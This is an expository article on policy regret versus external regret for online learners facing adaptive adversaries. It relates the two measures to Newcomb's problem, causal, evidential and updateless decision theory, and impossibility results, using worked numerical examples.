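# Policy regret against adaptive adversaries and its relation to policy-level evaluation in Newcomb-like problems

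## What are regret, adaptive adversaries and Newcomb's problem?

Policy regret measures how well a learning algorithm has done in an environment that reacts to its behaviour. It is the algorithm's total loss minus the loss it would have had if it had followed some other course of action from the start and the environment had reacted to that course. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) introduced the term in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. They argued that the usual measure, external regret, loses much of its meaning once the environment adapts, because it replaces the algorithm's action in each round but keeps the environment's reactions to the original actions.

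Newcomb's problem raises a similar difficulty. In this thought experiment, a predictor sets the payoffs according to what it expects a person to choose, which makes it hard to work out what the person would have got by choosing otherwise. Some decision theorists respond by comparing whole policies instead of single acts. Policy regret also compares whole courses of action, which raises the question of how far the two ideas coincide.

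### The repeated game

Online learning is the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm repeatedly acts, observes the result and adjusts. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, contrasts it with batch learning, where an algorithm analyses a dataset once and takes in no new data afterwards. Stock-market investment, online advertising and adaptive medical trials are all online learning problems, and each is modelled as a repeated game between a learner and an adversary.

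The game lasts $T$ rounds. In each round, the learner, a randomised algorithm, assigns a probability to each of $K$ actions and draws one. It then suffers a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 is best. The adversary is whatever sets the losses, such as a stock market or a predictor, and it need not intend any harm.

A learner needs randomness to guarantee low regret. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, states that for every deterministic learner there is a table of losses, fixed before play, on which the learner loses 1 in every round while some single action loses at most $T/K$ in total. To build the table, one runs the learner's algorithm ahead of time and, in each round, assigns a loss of 1 to the action it is about to pick and 0 to all the others. The losses in the table add up to $T$, so at least one of the $K$ actions has a total loss of at most $T/K$. The construction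 fails against a learner that draws its actions at random, because nobody knows the draws in advance.

What the learner sees after each round also matters. With full information, it sees the loss of every action. A small investor who buys one stock each morning has full information, because the evening prices of all the other stocks are public. With bandit feedback, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. A doctor who gives a patient one treatment, for example, finds out how that treatment worked but not how the others would have worked. A bandit learner therefore has to try actions that look poor in some rounds, in case they are better than they look. When the adversary adapts, even a learner with full information sees only the loss each action would have caused in that round given the actual history, not the losses that would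 have followed a different history.

### What the adversary reacts to

An adaptive adversary can make the learner's loss in a round depend on the learner's earlier actions as well as the current one. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) explain in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* that a deterministic adversary with unlimited computing power can work out before the first round how it will respond to every sequence of actions the learner might take. Its strategy is then a list of functions $f_1, \ldots, f_T$, where $f_t(x_1, \ldots, x_t)$ is the learner's loss in round $t$ after taking actions $x_1, \ldots, x_t$. If the learner has two actions to choose from in each round, $f_1$ specifies two losses, $f_2$ specifies four and $f_{10}$ specifies 1,024. The learner never sees these functions, only the losses for the sequence of actions it takes.

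Arora and colleagues use the same description and regard it as equivalent to the more familiar picture of two players who move in turn. It captures all of the adversary's responsiveness, because the table already contains every response. It also allows random moves, since an adversary can draw all its random numbers before play and then fix the functions. Policy regret relies on there being a definite answer to what would have happened had the learner acted differently, and the table provides one in its entries for the other sequence of actions.

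Adversaries differ in how much of the history their loss functions use. The weakest is the oblivious adversary, whose loss in a round depends only on the action in that round, so that $f_t(x_1, \ldots, x_t) = \ell_t(x_t)$ for some function $\ell_t$ of a single action. For example, how wet a walker gets today depends on the rain and on whether she carries an umbrella today, and her past choices do not affect the rain. The table that defeats a deterministic learner is also an oblivious adversary.

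An adversary has memory $m$ if its loss depends only on the current action and the $m$ actions before it, $x_{t-m}, \ldots, x_t$. An oblivious adversary therefore has memory 0. An investor who pays a fixed commission whenever she switches stocks faces an adversary with memory 1, because her loss today depends on today's stock and on whether she held the same one yesterday. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues write this as an oblivious loss $\ell_t(x_t)$ plus 1 in every round where $x_t$ differs from $x_{t-1}$. The sum can reach 2, and halving it returns it to the range from 0 to 1.

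With unbounded memory, $f_t$ may depend on the learner's entire record. A chess player who prepares for a match by studying every game the opponent has played is an adversary of this kind, because one strange opening from years ago may still affect the player's reply. An adversary with a long memory need not be hostile. Slivkins's examples of adaptive adversaries include shoppers who buy a new product at a discount, grow to like it and spread the word, so that more people later pay the full price.

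### Regret, Hedge and EXP3

Total loss is a poor measure of learning, because an adversary can set every loss to 1, and then every learner loses $T$. Researchers therefore judge a learner by its regret, which is its loss minus the loss of a comparator, an alternative course of action. The simplest comparator repeats one action throughout, usually the action that turns out best in hindsight. By this standard, the walker has to do about as well as the better of two habits, always carrying the umbrella and never carrying it, but she doesn't have to match a clairvoyant who takes it on exactly the wet days.

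Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than $T$, so that regret per round tends to zero. A regret of $\sqrt{T}$ is 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and 1,000 after a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. A regret of $T/10$ is linear, so the learner averages a tenth of a point per round less than the comparator however long it plays.

Hedge is the standard algorithm for full information. It keeps a running total $L_{t-1}(a)$ of the loss of each action $a$ over the rounds so far, and in round $t$ it picks $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(a)}$. Actions that have done well get more probability, and the number $\eta$, the learning rate, governs how sharply the probabilities respond. For an oblivious adversary, Seldin proves that Hedge's expected regret is at most

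$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2}.$$

The first term is large when the learner adjusts too slowly and the second when it overreacts. Choosing $\eta = \sqrt{2 \ln K / T}$ balances them and gives a bound of $\sqrt{2T \ln K}$. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the learning rate is about 0.012 and the bound is about 118. If one action's total loss is 100 points lower than the other's, Hedge is a little over three times as likely to choose it, but still sometimes chooses the other. The proof tracks the sum of the weights $e^{-\eta L_t(a)}$. This sum shrinks as Hedge's expected losses grow, but it can never fall below the weight of the best single action, which limits how much more Hedge can lose than that action.

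EXP3 does the same with bandit feedback. It receives only one loss per round, so it has to estimate the running totals. Each round, it divides the loss of the action it played by the probability of playing that action, and enters 0 for every other action. If an action has probability 0.2 and loss 0.5, EXP3 records 2.5 for it one time in five and 0 otherwise, which averages to the true loss of 0.5. The noise in these estimates adds a factor of $\sqrt{K}$ to the regret bound. EXP3's expected regret is at most $\sqrt{2KT \ln K}$, or about 167 in the example with two actions and 10,000 rounds.

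No learner can guarantee regret of lower order than $\sqrt{T}$ against oblivious adversaries. Suppose each action's loss in each round is 0 or 1, decided by an independent toss of a fair coin. No action is better than another in expectation, so every learner has an expected total loss of $T/2$. But the action that turns out best of the $K$ will have lost less by chance, and for large $K$ and $T$ the learner's expected regret is about $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} T \ln K}$.

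When the adversary adapts, it is less clear which action was best. Slivkins describes a learner that always plays action 1 while action 2 looks much better throughout, although action 1 might have looked better if the learner had always played action 2. External regret for not playing action 2 is calculated from the adversary's reactions to what the learner actually played, whereas policy regret uses the reactions that would have followed if the learner had always played action 2.

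### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who first formulated it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. Smaller amounts preserve the conflict and make the arithmetic easier.

In Newcomb's problem, a person faces two boxes, a clear one that holds 1 and an opaque one that holds either 10 or 0. The person may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, putting 10 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and leaving the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The person knows all of this except the forecast.

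| Choice | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 10 | 0 |
| Two-boxing | 11 | 1 |

Two-boxing pays 1 more than one-boxing in each column, but one-boxers usually get 10 and two-boxers usually get 1.

Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would bring about. The choice cannot affect a forecast that already exists, so two-boxing is the rational choice under this theory. If $q$ is the probability that the opaque box is full, one-boxing is worth $10q$ and two-boxing is worth $10q + 1$, which is higher for every $q$.

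Evidential decision theory ranks acts by their expected outcome, given that one performs them. If the predictor is right nine times in ten for either choice, one-boxing has an expected value of 9 and two-boxing has an expected value of 2, so one-boxing is the rational choice under this theory.

In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai first set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), an agent ranks complete mappings from inputs to outputs, as judged before any input arrives. It then follows the best mapping whatever input it receives. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast depends on which mapping the agent has, so a mapping that leads to one-boxing usually goes with a full box, and the agent one-boxes.

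Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing only if the predictor is accurate enough, and the threshold depends on the payoffs. With 10 and 1 in the boxes, the predictor must be right more than 55 per cent of the time, while at the original stakes anything above 50.05 per cent is enough. Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing however accurate the predictor is. To the complaint that one-boxers end up richer, causal decision theorists reply that the problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality.

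Causal decision theorists can also grant that a person who sees the problem coming may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, since the disposition will influence the forecast, while holding that one-boxing itself is irrational (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Updateless decision theory recommends the same choice in advance and at the time of acting. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes it as doing whatever one's earlier self would have committed to do. In the formal version in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011), the agent computes the expected utility of every mapping once, without using any input, and then looks up its answer. Causal and updateless theorists can thus agree about which disposition to acquire beforehand but disagree about what to do once the boxes are on the table.

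Theorems about regret use losses, so the payoffs in Newcomb's problem must be converted. They run from 0 to 11 here, so a payoff $r$ becomes a loss of $\ell = 1 - r/11$, which lies between 0 and 1. One-boxing then has a loss of 1/11 if the opaque box is full and 1 if it is empty, and two-boxing has a loss of 0 if it is full and 10/11 if it is empty. Regret in payoffs is the comparator's total minus the learner's, which is 11 times the regret in losses. For example, a learner that gets 1 in a round where the comparator gets 10 adds 9 to its regret in payoffs, or 9/11 in losses.

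## What does policy regret measure that external regret does not?

External regret and policy regret differ only in how they calculate the comparator's loss. For a comparator that repeats one action $y$ in all $T$ rounds, external regret is

$$\max_{y}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( f_t(X_1,\ldots,X_{t-1},X_t) - f_t(X_1,\ldots,X_{t-1},y) \Big)\right]$$

and policy regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\ldots,X_t)\right] - \min_{y} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\ldots,y).$$

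Here $X_t$ is the action the learner draws in round $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over its random draws. The comparator's loss in round $t$ is $f_t(X_1,\ldots,X_{t-1},y)$ under external regret and $f_t(y,\ldots,y)$ under policy regret. The first expression replaces only the learner's current action with $y$, while the second replaces its earlier actions as well.

With two actions, the adversary's function for round 10 has 1,024 entries, one for each possible sequence of ten actions. External regret uses the two entries that begin with the learner's actual first nine actions. Policy regret uses the entry for the ten actions the learner took and the two entries for repeating one action ten times. A learner with full information sees both entries for external regret after the round, so it can track how each action would have done by that standard. To do the same for policy regret, it would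 need to know something about how the adversary reacts, because it sees the entry for repeating an action ten times only if it played that action in all of the first nine rounds.

Policy regret and external regret are equal against an oblivious adversary, because $f_t(X_1,\ldots,X_{t-1},y)$ and $f_t(y,\ldots,y)$ both equal $\ell_t(y)$. The external regret bounds for Hedge and EXP3 against oblivious adversaries therefore also bound policy regret.

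*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz et al., 2018) defines a family of measures that connects external regret and policy regret. Each measure keeps the learner's actions up to some point and replaces the later ones with a fixed action $y$. Replacing only the current action gives external regret, and replacing every action so far gives policy regret. If the adversary has memory $m$, replacing the current action and the $m$ before it also gives policy regret, because earlier actions don't affect the current loss.

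In policy regret, the comparator's total is a fixed number for a given adversary, whereas in external regret it depends on the learner's own random draws, so one must specify when to pick the best $y$. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) calls the version above pseudo-regret, which uses the action that is best on average over the draws. A stricter version, expected regret, uses the best action for each sequence of draws and then averages, so it is never smaller. For policy regret the two versions are equal.

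### A predictor that copies the last choice

A repeated Newcomb problem shows how far apart the measures can be. Suppose the predictor expects the learner to repeat itself. It fills the opaque box exactly when the learner one-boxed in the previous round, and the box starts full. This adversary has memory 1. Its payoffs are those of the Newcomb table, with the learner's previous choice in place of the forecast:

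| Choice now | One-boxed last round | Two-boxed last round |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 10 | 0 |
| Two-boxing | 11 | 1 |

The game lasts 100 rounds, and all the figures below, which are in payoffs, follow directly from the two definitions.

In policy regret, the comparator's total does not depend on what the learner does. One-boxing in every round keeps the box full and earns $100 \times 10 = 1{,}000$. Two-boxing in every round earns 11 in the first round, when the box is still full, and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 110, so one-boxing is the better comparator.

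A learner that always one-boxes earns this 1,000, so its policy regret is 0. To find its external regret, we keep the boxes as they were, full in all 100 rounds, and change only the choices. Two-boxing in every round would then earn $100 \times 11 = 1{,}100$, so the external regret is 100.

A learner that always two-boxes earns 110, so its policy regret is $1{,}000 - 110 = 890$. Its external regret is 0, because external regret keeps the box's contents fixed. The box was full in the first round and empty afterwards, so one-boxing throughout would have earned only 10.

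A learner that alternates, starting with one-boxing, gets 10 in the first round. In each of the 50 even rounds it two-boxes after having one-boxed, and gets 11. In the other 49 odd rounds it one-boxes after having two-boxed, finds the box empty and gets 0. Its total is $10 + 550 = 560$, and its policy regret is 440. The box was full in 51 rounds and empty in 49. Two-boxing in every round with those contents would earn $51 \times 11 + 49 \times 1 = 610$, so the learner's external regret is 50.

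| Learner | Total payoff | Best external comparator | External regret | Best policy comparator | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-boxes | 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Alternates | 560 | 610 | 50 | 1,000 | 440 |
| Always two-boxes | 110 | 110 | 0 | 1,000 | 890 |

External regret ranks the three learners in the reverse order of their earnings because it holds the box's contents fixed, and two-boxing pays 1 more than one-boxing whatever the box contains. Two-boxing is therefore always the best comparator, and a learner's external regret equals the number of rounds in which it one-boxed. This calculation applies the causal decision theorist's argument for two-boxing to each round and adds up the results.

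But one-boxing also fills the next box. In every round except the last, it loses 1 immediately and gains 10 a round later, so it raises external regret by 1 and lowers policy regret by 9. No strategy for this game keeps both measures low over many rounds.

The highest possible total is 1,001, which a learner gets by one-boxing 99 times and two-boxing in the last round, when the choice can no longer affect a later box. This play has a policy regret of $-1$ and an external regret of 99. Policy regret can be negative because it compares the learner only with the best single repeated action, and a learner that varies its actions can sometimes do better.

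### The complaint about the external benchmark

Nobody could earn the total of 1,100 in the example. It requires two-boxing and finding the opaque box full in every round, but this predictor leaves the box empty after each round of two-boxing. Arora and colleagues make the general objection that, to get the external comparator's loss, a learner would have to play one sequence in secret while the adversary reacted to another. They call this "not a feasible situation" and see no reason to treat the resulting number as an interesting baseline. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues likewise call the comparator's term "hardly interpretable" when the adversary is adaptive.

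Their second objection is that a learner can lower its external regret without doing any better. External regret is the learner's loss minus the comparator's, so it also falls when the comparator's loss rises. Suppose an adversary responds to a certain action by giving every action a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that finds this action and repeats it suffers a loss of 1 in almost every round. So does every external comparator, since it faces the losses that the learner's play produced. External regret then stops growing, which is the best result one could hope for by that measure, although the learner has found the worst action available. Arora and colleagues regard this as cheating. The argument requires that some other action would have led to lower losses, so the adversary cannot be as hostile as possible.

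Always two-boxing against the copying predictor has the same effect, because from the second round on the opaque box is empty and adds nothing to any comparator's payoff.

A learner cannot lower its policy regret by raising the comparator's loss, because the comparator's total loss against a given adversary is the same for every learner. Policy regret therefore ranks learners against that adversary in the same order as their expected losses do. It also compares each learner's loss with that of the best repeated action, which shows whether the learner could have avoided some of its loss by repeating a single action.

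External regret depends only on losses that the adversary actually assigned in some round of the game. Policy regret also depends on how the adversary would have behaved over a whole history that never happened, so the learner's observations may not determine it, even with full information. For example, a learner that two-boxes 100 times against the copying predictor sees one full box followed by 99 empty ones. With full information, it also sees what one-boxing would have paid from the same boxes in each round. An oblivious adversary that had fixed those contents in advance would have produced the same observations, but the learner's policy regret would have been 0 instead of 890.

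### Where the idea came from

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues trace the definition that later became policy regret to *On Sequential Strategies for Loss Functions with Memory* (Merhav, Ordentlich and colleagues, 2002). The paper studies losses that depend on past as well as present actions, for applications in which actions have long-term effects or switching between actions adds to the loss. Its learner has full information and competes with a set of reference strategies. The paper assigns each strategy the loss it would have had if the learner had used it throughout.

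Merhav and colleagues also found that memory slows learning. Over $n$ rounds, their learner's average loss exceeds that of the best strategy by an amount of order $n^{-1/3}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for earlier methods when losses have no memory. Ignoring constants, the excess after a million rounds is 0.01 per round with memory and 0.001 without. But Arora and colleagues point out that Merhav and colleagues did not criticise external regret.

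In *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, de Farias and Megiddo (2003) studied a learner that repeatedly chooses which of several "experts" to follow, where an expert is any strategy for playing the game. Standard algorithms for this problem compare the experts against the opponent's actual sequence of moves. De Farias and Megiddo objected that different experts may lead the opponent to make different moves, so the comparison makes sense only if the opponent's choices are independent of the learner's.

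They illustrated the point with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move.

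Over 100 rounds against a tit-for-tat opponent, a learner that always defects earns 5 once and 1 in the other 99 rounds, or 104 in total. Its external regret is 0, because defecting was the better reply to every move the opponent made. If it had always cooperated, the opponent would have cooperated too and the learner would have earned 300, so its policy regret is 196. De Farias and Megiddo write that the learner "would regret very much" its choice if it later found out the opponent's strategy. The copying predictor also plays tit-for-tat, but it fills the box instead of cooperating.

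De Farias and Megiddo's remedy, the Strategic Experts Algorithm, divides the game into phases and follows one expert throughout each phase. A phase lasts one round the first time the algorithm picks a given expert, two rounds the second time, and so on. In phase $i$ it picks an expert at random with probability $1/i$, and otherwise picks the one with the highest average reward. That average covers only the rounds in which the algorithm followed the expert, and excludes rewards the expert might have earned against the opponent's moves in other rounds.

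With longer phases, each expert's record better reflects the opponent's reactions. Against tit-for-tat, an expert that always defects may get 5 in the first round of a phase but gets 1 in every later round, so its average over a phase of $s$ rounds is at most $1 + 4/s$. An expert that always cooperates averages at least $3 - 3/s$. As the phases lengthen, these averages approach 1 and 3, and the algorithm learns to cooperate.

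This algorithm has two proven guarantees. The first is that, whatever the opponent does, its long-run average reward is at least as high as the average that any expert achieved in the rounds when the algorithm followed it. This guarantee is limited because an expert's record can suffer from what the algorithm did before following it. The second, stronger guarantee is that the algorithm does as well as the best expert would have done if followed from the start. It holds only if the opponent is "flexible", which means that an expert's average reward over a long stretch tends to the same limit whatever happened earlier. Tit-for-tat is flexible because it depends only on the other player's last move. An opponent that rewards only players who open with a secret sequence of moves is not flexible, because a learner gets only one chance to guess the sequence.

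De Farias and Megiddo published a longer analysis in 2006, with several variants of the method. They did not express their results as regret bounds, which makes them hard to compare with other work in the field. Other researchers continued to use external regret for adaptive adversaries. Maillard and Munos did so in 2010 for adversaries that treat some histories as equivalent, and Arora and colleagues consider those bounds difficult to interpret because they are stated in terms of external regret. In 2012, Arora and colleagues expressed the older comparison as a regret, named it policy regret and applied it to learners with bandit feedback.

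Researchers who study reactive opponents have since largely accepted the argument. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) describes external regret as inadequate for adaptive adversaries and policy regret as the natural benchmark for strategic ones. Its definition of policy regret differs slightly from the one above because it evaluates the comparator against the response the adversary eventually settles into. Under that definition, always two-boxing against the copying predictor would count as 100 instead of 110, since the full box in the first round is excluded.

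### The case for external regret

External regret remains in wide use, partly because learners can keep it low against every adaptive adversary. The proof for Hedge tracks the sum of the weights as the losses arrive, and it works however the adversary chose those losses, provided it sets them before the learner draws its action for the round. With bandit feedback, a variant of EXP3 called EXP3.P achieves a similar result. *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016) reports that the external regret of EXP3.P against an adaptive adversary is of order $\sqrt{TK\log(K/\delta)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is stronger than a bound on pseudo-regret because it covers the regret on the actual sequence of draws.

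No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary, so Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues warn that the results for EXP3 are easy to misunderstand. A learner can satisfy a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ on external regret while its policy regret grows in proportion to $T$, as happens when it always two-boxes against the copying predictor.

Under some kinds of feedback, learners can't guarantee even sublinear external regret. *Bounded Memory Adversarial Bandits with Composite Anonymous Delayed Feedback* (2022) considers a learner that receives each loss in pieces over several rounds and sees only the sum of the pieces that arrive in each round. In this setting, an adversary with memory 1 can force every learner to have linear external regret. The guarantee of sublinear external regret against all adaptive adversaries therefore depends on learners getting the ordinary feedback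 at the end of each round.

External regret also has a sound interpretation if one considers the rounds separately. Divided by $T$, it is the average immediate gain from switching to $y$ in a single round picked at random. Such a switch is possible, since in round $t$ the learner had the history $X_1,\ldots,X_{t-1}$ and could have played $y$. Only playing $y$ in every round while keeping the original history is impossible.

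External regret leaves out how an action affects later rounds. Against the copying predictor, a learner that always one-boxes could have gained 1 by two-boxing in round 50, but it would then have lost 10 in round 51. External regret counts only the gain. In round 100, the final round, two-boxing would have left the learner 1 better off because there is no later round in which to lose.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi concede that the meaning of regret is "ambiguous" when the adversary adapts, but they note that game theory defines equilibrium similarly. In equilibrium, a player has no reason to behave differently provided the opponent does not react to the change. If all the players in a repeated game have sublinear external regret, the overall pattern of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by switching to a single fixed action while the others played as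 before. A researcher checking whether play has reached such an equilibrium therefore needs external regret rather than policy regret.

Okumura (2025), in *Robust Learning with Private Information*, recalls that in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, low external regret secures the value of the game in the long run. The value is the average payoff a player can guarantee against the best possible opponent. Whatever mixture of moves the opponent has made, some single action would have earned at least the value against that mixture, and a learner with low external regret does almost as well as that action. The argument uses the action's total only as a benchmark, so it holds whether or not anyone could have earned that total.

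Outside zero-sum games, the same reasoning guarantees a minimum payoff that may be far below what the learner could earn. In the copying-predictor game, a learner can guarantee 1 per round by two-boxing, even if the opaque box is always empty. A learner that always two-boxes meets this guarantee by averaging 1.1 per round, although it could have averaged 10.

Okumura shows that pursuing low external regret can reduce a learner's payoff. In one example, an advertiser repeatedly bids for space that has a fixed value to it, and a platform that doesn't know this value sets the price. Suppose the value is either 0.2 or 0.4. The platform first charges 0.3 for a while. A learner with low external regret soon bids high if its value is 0.4 and low if it is 0.2, which reveals the value. The platform then charges slightly less than that value for the rest of the game. Bidding high is the best reply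 to the new price, so external regret stays low, but the advertiser keeps almost none of the benefit. Okumura proves that an adaptive platform can do this to every learner with sublinear external regret.

Policy regret can also miss the problem. If the advertiser's value is 0.4, bidding high from the start also reveals it and leads to a price near 0.4, while bidding low throughout earns nothing. The advertiser therefore has almost no policy regret relative to these two repeated actions. But if it had bid low while the platform tested it and high afterwards, the platform would have estimated its value at 0.2, and the advertiser would have gained about 0.2 in each later round. Its policy regret is large only if the comparators include plans that change action during the game.

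## Why can no learner guarantee low policy regret against unlimited memory?

An adversary with unlimited memory can make every later loss depend on the learner's first action, which the learner must choose before seeing anything. Arora and colleagues use such an adversary to prove that every learner has linear policy regret against some adaptive adversary, even if the only comparators are single actions repeated throughout.

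The proof takes any learner and any action $y$ that it plays in round 1 with some positive probability $p$. The adversary charges nothing in round 1. In every later round it sets

$$f_t(x_1,\ldots,x_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_1 = y \\ 0 & \text{if } x_1 \neq y. \end{cases}$$

Let $p$ be the probability that the learner starts with $y$. If it does, it loses 1 in each of the remaining $T-1$ rounds. Otherwise it loses nothing, so its expected loss is $p(T-1)$. Repeating any action other than $y$ incurs no loss, so the best comparator's loss is 0 and the policy regret is also $p(T-1)$. The probabilities of the $K$ possible first actions add up to 1, so the most likely one has probability at least $1/K$. If the adversary chooses that action as $y$, the policy regret is at least $(T-1)/K$. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the adversary can force a policy regret of at least 4,999.5 on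 any learner.

The learner's external regret is zero. After its first move, all actions have the same loss in each round, so changing only the current action would not change the loss.

The result becomes stronger if the adversary bases the loss in every later round on the learner's first action, assigning 0 if it was the one the learner was least likely to choose and 1 otherwise. The learner starts with that action with probability at most $1/K$, so its policy regret is at least $(1-1/K)(T-1)$. With ten actions, its expected loss is at least 0.9 in every round after the first, although repeating that action throughout would have incurred no loss.

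The theorem holds because one can choose the adversary after seeing the learner's algorithm, though not its random draws. No single adversary of this kind defeats every learner, because a learner that happens to start with a safe action loses nothing.

### A first move that cannot be undone

Better learning doesn't help against this adversary, because the learner can't go back and change its first action. Even if it works out exactly what the adversary is doing by the end of round 2, further rounds only add to its loss.

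The same thing can happen in a repeated Newcomb problem. Suppose the opaque box starts full, and the predictor fills all later boxes if the learner one-boxes in round 1 and leaves them empty otherwise. A contrary predictor fills the later boxes only if the learner two-boxes in round 1. Over 100 rounds, always one-boxing earns 1,000 with the first predictor, and always two-boxing earns 1,100 with the contrary one. A learner that starts by two-boxing can earn at most 110 with the first predictor, and one that starts by one-boxing can earn at most 109 with the contrary one. A learner that tosses a fair coin for its first choice still has an expected policy regret of at least 395.5 with the first predictor and 495.5 with the contrary one.

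*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives an example in which the other player is cooperative. The learner chooses a row, its partner chooses a column, and the table shows the learner's payoff.

| Learner's action | Partner plays $b^1$ | Partner plays $b^2$ | Partner plays $b^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a^1$ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $a^2$ | 0 | 2 | 1 |

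One possible partner plays $b^1$ until the learner plays $a^2$, then switches permanently to $b^3$. Another plays $b^2$ until the learner plays $a^1$, then also switches permanently to $b^3$. Game theorists call such strategies grim triggers. A learner that knew which partner it had would earn 2 per round with either. A learner that doesn't know can do no better than choose an action by a fair coin toss and stick to it, which earns an average of 1.5 per round with each partner. Loftin and Oliehoek concede that grim triggers may seem unrealistic between cooperating players, but they think an agent might reasonably fall back on a safe option after its partner makes an unexpected move.

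### An adversary that copies EXP3

Arora and colleagues also describe an adversary that defeats one algorithm, EXP3. The probabilities EXP3 gives to its actions depend only on its past actions and losses, so the adversary can compute them. It then sets each action's loss equal to its current probability, so an action that EXP3 would play with probability 0.7 has a loss of 0.7.

This pushes EXP3 towards equal probabilities. The more likely an action is, the larger its loss, so its running total tends to rise faster than the others and its probability falls. Arora and colleagues state that the probabilities converge to the uniform distribution and that EXP3 has linear loss, whereas repeating any single action gives sublinear loss. They omit the proof, but both losses are easy to work out for the version of EXP3 described earlier.

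EXP3 plays action $j$ with probability $p_j$ and then loses $p_j$, so its expected loss in a round is $\sum_j p_j^2$. With $K$ actions, this sum is at least $1/K$, with equality when all the probabilities are equal. Over $T$ rounds EXP3 therefore loses at least $T/K$ in expectation, which is 5,000 with two actions and 10,000 rounds.

Now suppose a learner repeats one action $y$ while the adversary goes on computing what EXP3 would do with the same history. The loss of $y$ always equals the probability by which EXP3 divides it, so the running total for $y$ rises by exactly 1 per round while the other totals stay at 0. After $s$ rounds, the probability of $y$, and therefore its loss, is

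$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{\eta s}}.$$

The losses shrink exponentially and add up to about $\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{K}{K-1}$. The learning rate $\eta$ is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, so the total is of order $\sqrt{T}$. In the example with two actions and 10,000 rounds, $\eta$ is about 0.0083 and repeating either action gives a total loss of about 83. EXP3's policy regret is therefore more than 4,900, although its external regret stays within its usual bound of about 167.

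The learner can repair this mistake, unlike a bad first move. Suppose EXP3 gives both actions equal probability. If the learner then stops using EXP3 and repeats one action, that action's loss falls below 0.01 after about 550 rounds. EXP3 itself gains little from this, because an action's loss becomes low only when EXP3 has become unlikely to choose it.

### How quickly must an environment forgive?

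A guarantee requires excluding adversaries that punish a mistake forever. De Farias and Megiddo did so by requiring flexibility, which lets a learner estimate an action's value at any point in the game by repeating that action for long enough. In Loftin and Oliehoek's formal statement of the condition, each expert $e$ must have a number $\mu_e$ such that, after any history, the expert's average payoff over the next $s$ rounds differs from $\mu_e$ by at most $cs^{-r}$ in expectation. The constants $c$ and $r > 1/4$ must be the same for all histories.

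The copying predictor and tit-for-tat both meet this condition. The adversary that punishes a first move does not, because the average loss from repeating an action is 1 after some histories and 0 after others.

Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, study how fast recovery has to be. Their agent faces an unknown environment from a known countable list. The environment may involve chance and respond to the whole history. The agent aims to match the best long-run average reward that any policy could achieve there, a higher standard than matching the best repeated action.

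They call an environment recoverable if an agent that knew it could still reach the best long-run average after any finite series of mistakes. For any countable list of recoverable environments, they prove that one policy comes arbitrarily close to the best average infinitely often in each of them, though its average may drop in between.

To make the average reward stay at its best level, Ryabko and Hutter require value-stability, which limits how much early mistakes can reduce later reward. If an agent makes $k$ poor choices and then learns the true environment, it must be able to earn as much from then on as an agent that has acted optimally from the start, apart from a loss that grows more slowly than $k$ and an arbitrarily small loss per round. For any countable list of value-stable environments, one policy achieves the best long-run average in all of them.

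They show that a recovery loss proportional to $k$ is too large, using an example with two actions, $a$ and $b$. Action $a$ always gives a reward of 1. In one environment, $b$ always gives 0. In each of the others, $b$ gives 0 until the agent has played $a$ at least $s$ times and has played $b$ more times in a row than it has played $a$ in total. After that, $b$ gives 2. The number $s$ differs between environments, and the agent doesn't know it.

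An agent that eventually stops testing $b$ will miss the payoff of 2 in some environment with a larger $s$. An agent that keeps testing has to play $b$ each time for longer than it has played $a$ so far. If $b$ never pays, each test lowers its average payoff to 1/2 or less, while always playing $a$ would have averaged 1.

Value-stability is still not strictly necessary. Without the environment in which $b$ never yields a reward, the agent can safely keep trying $b$ until it yields a reward of 2, even though none of the remaining environments is value-stable. Whether an agent can learn in an environment therefore depends partly on which other environments it has to allow for.

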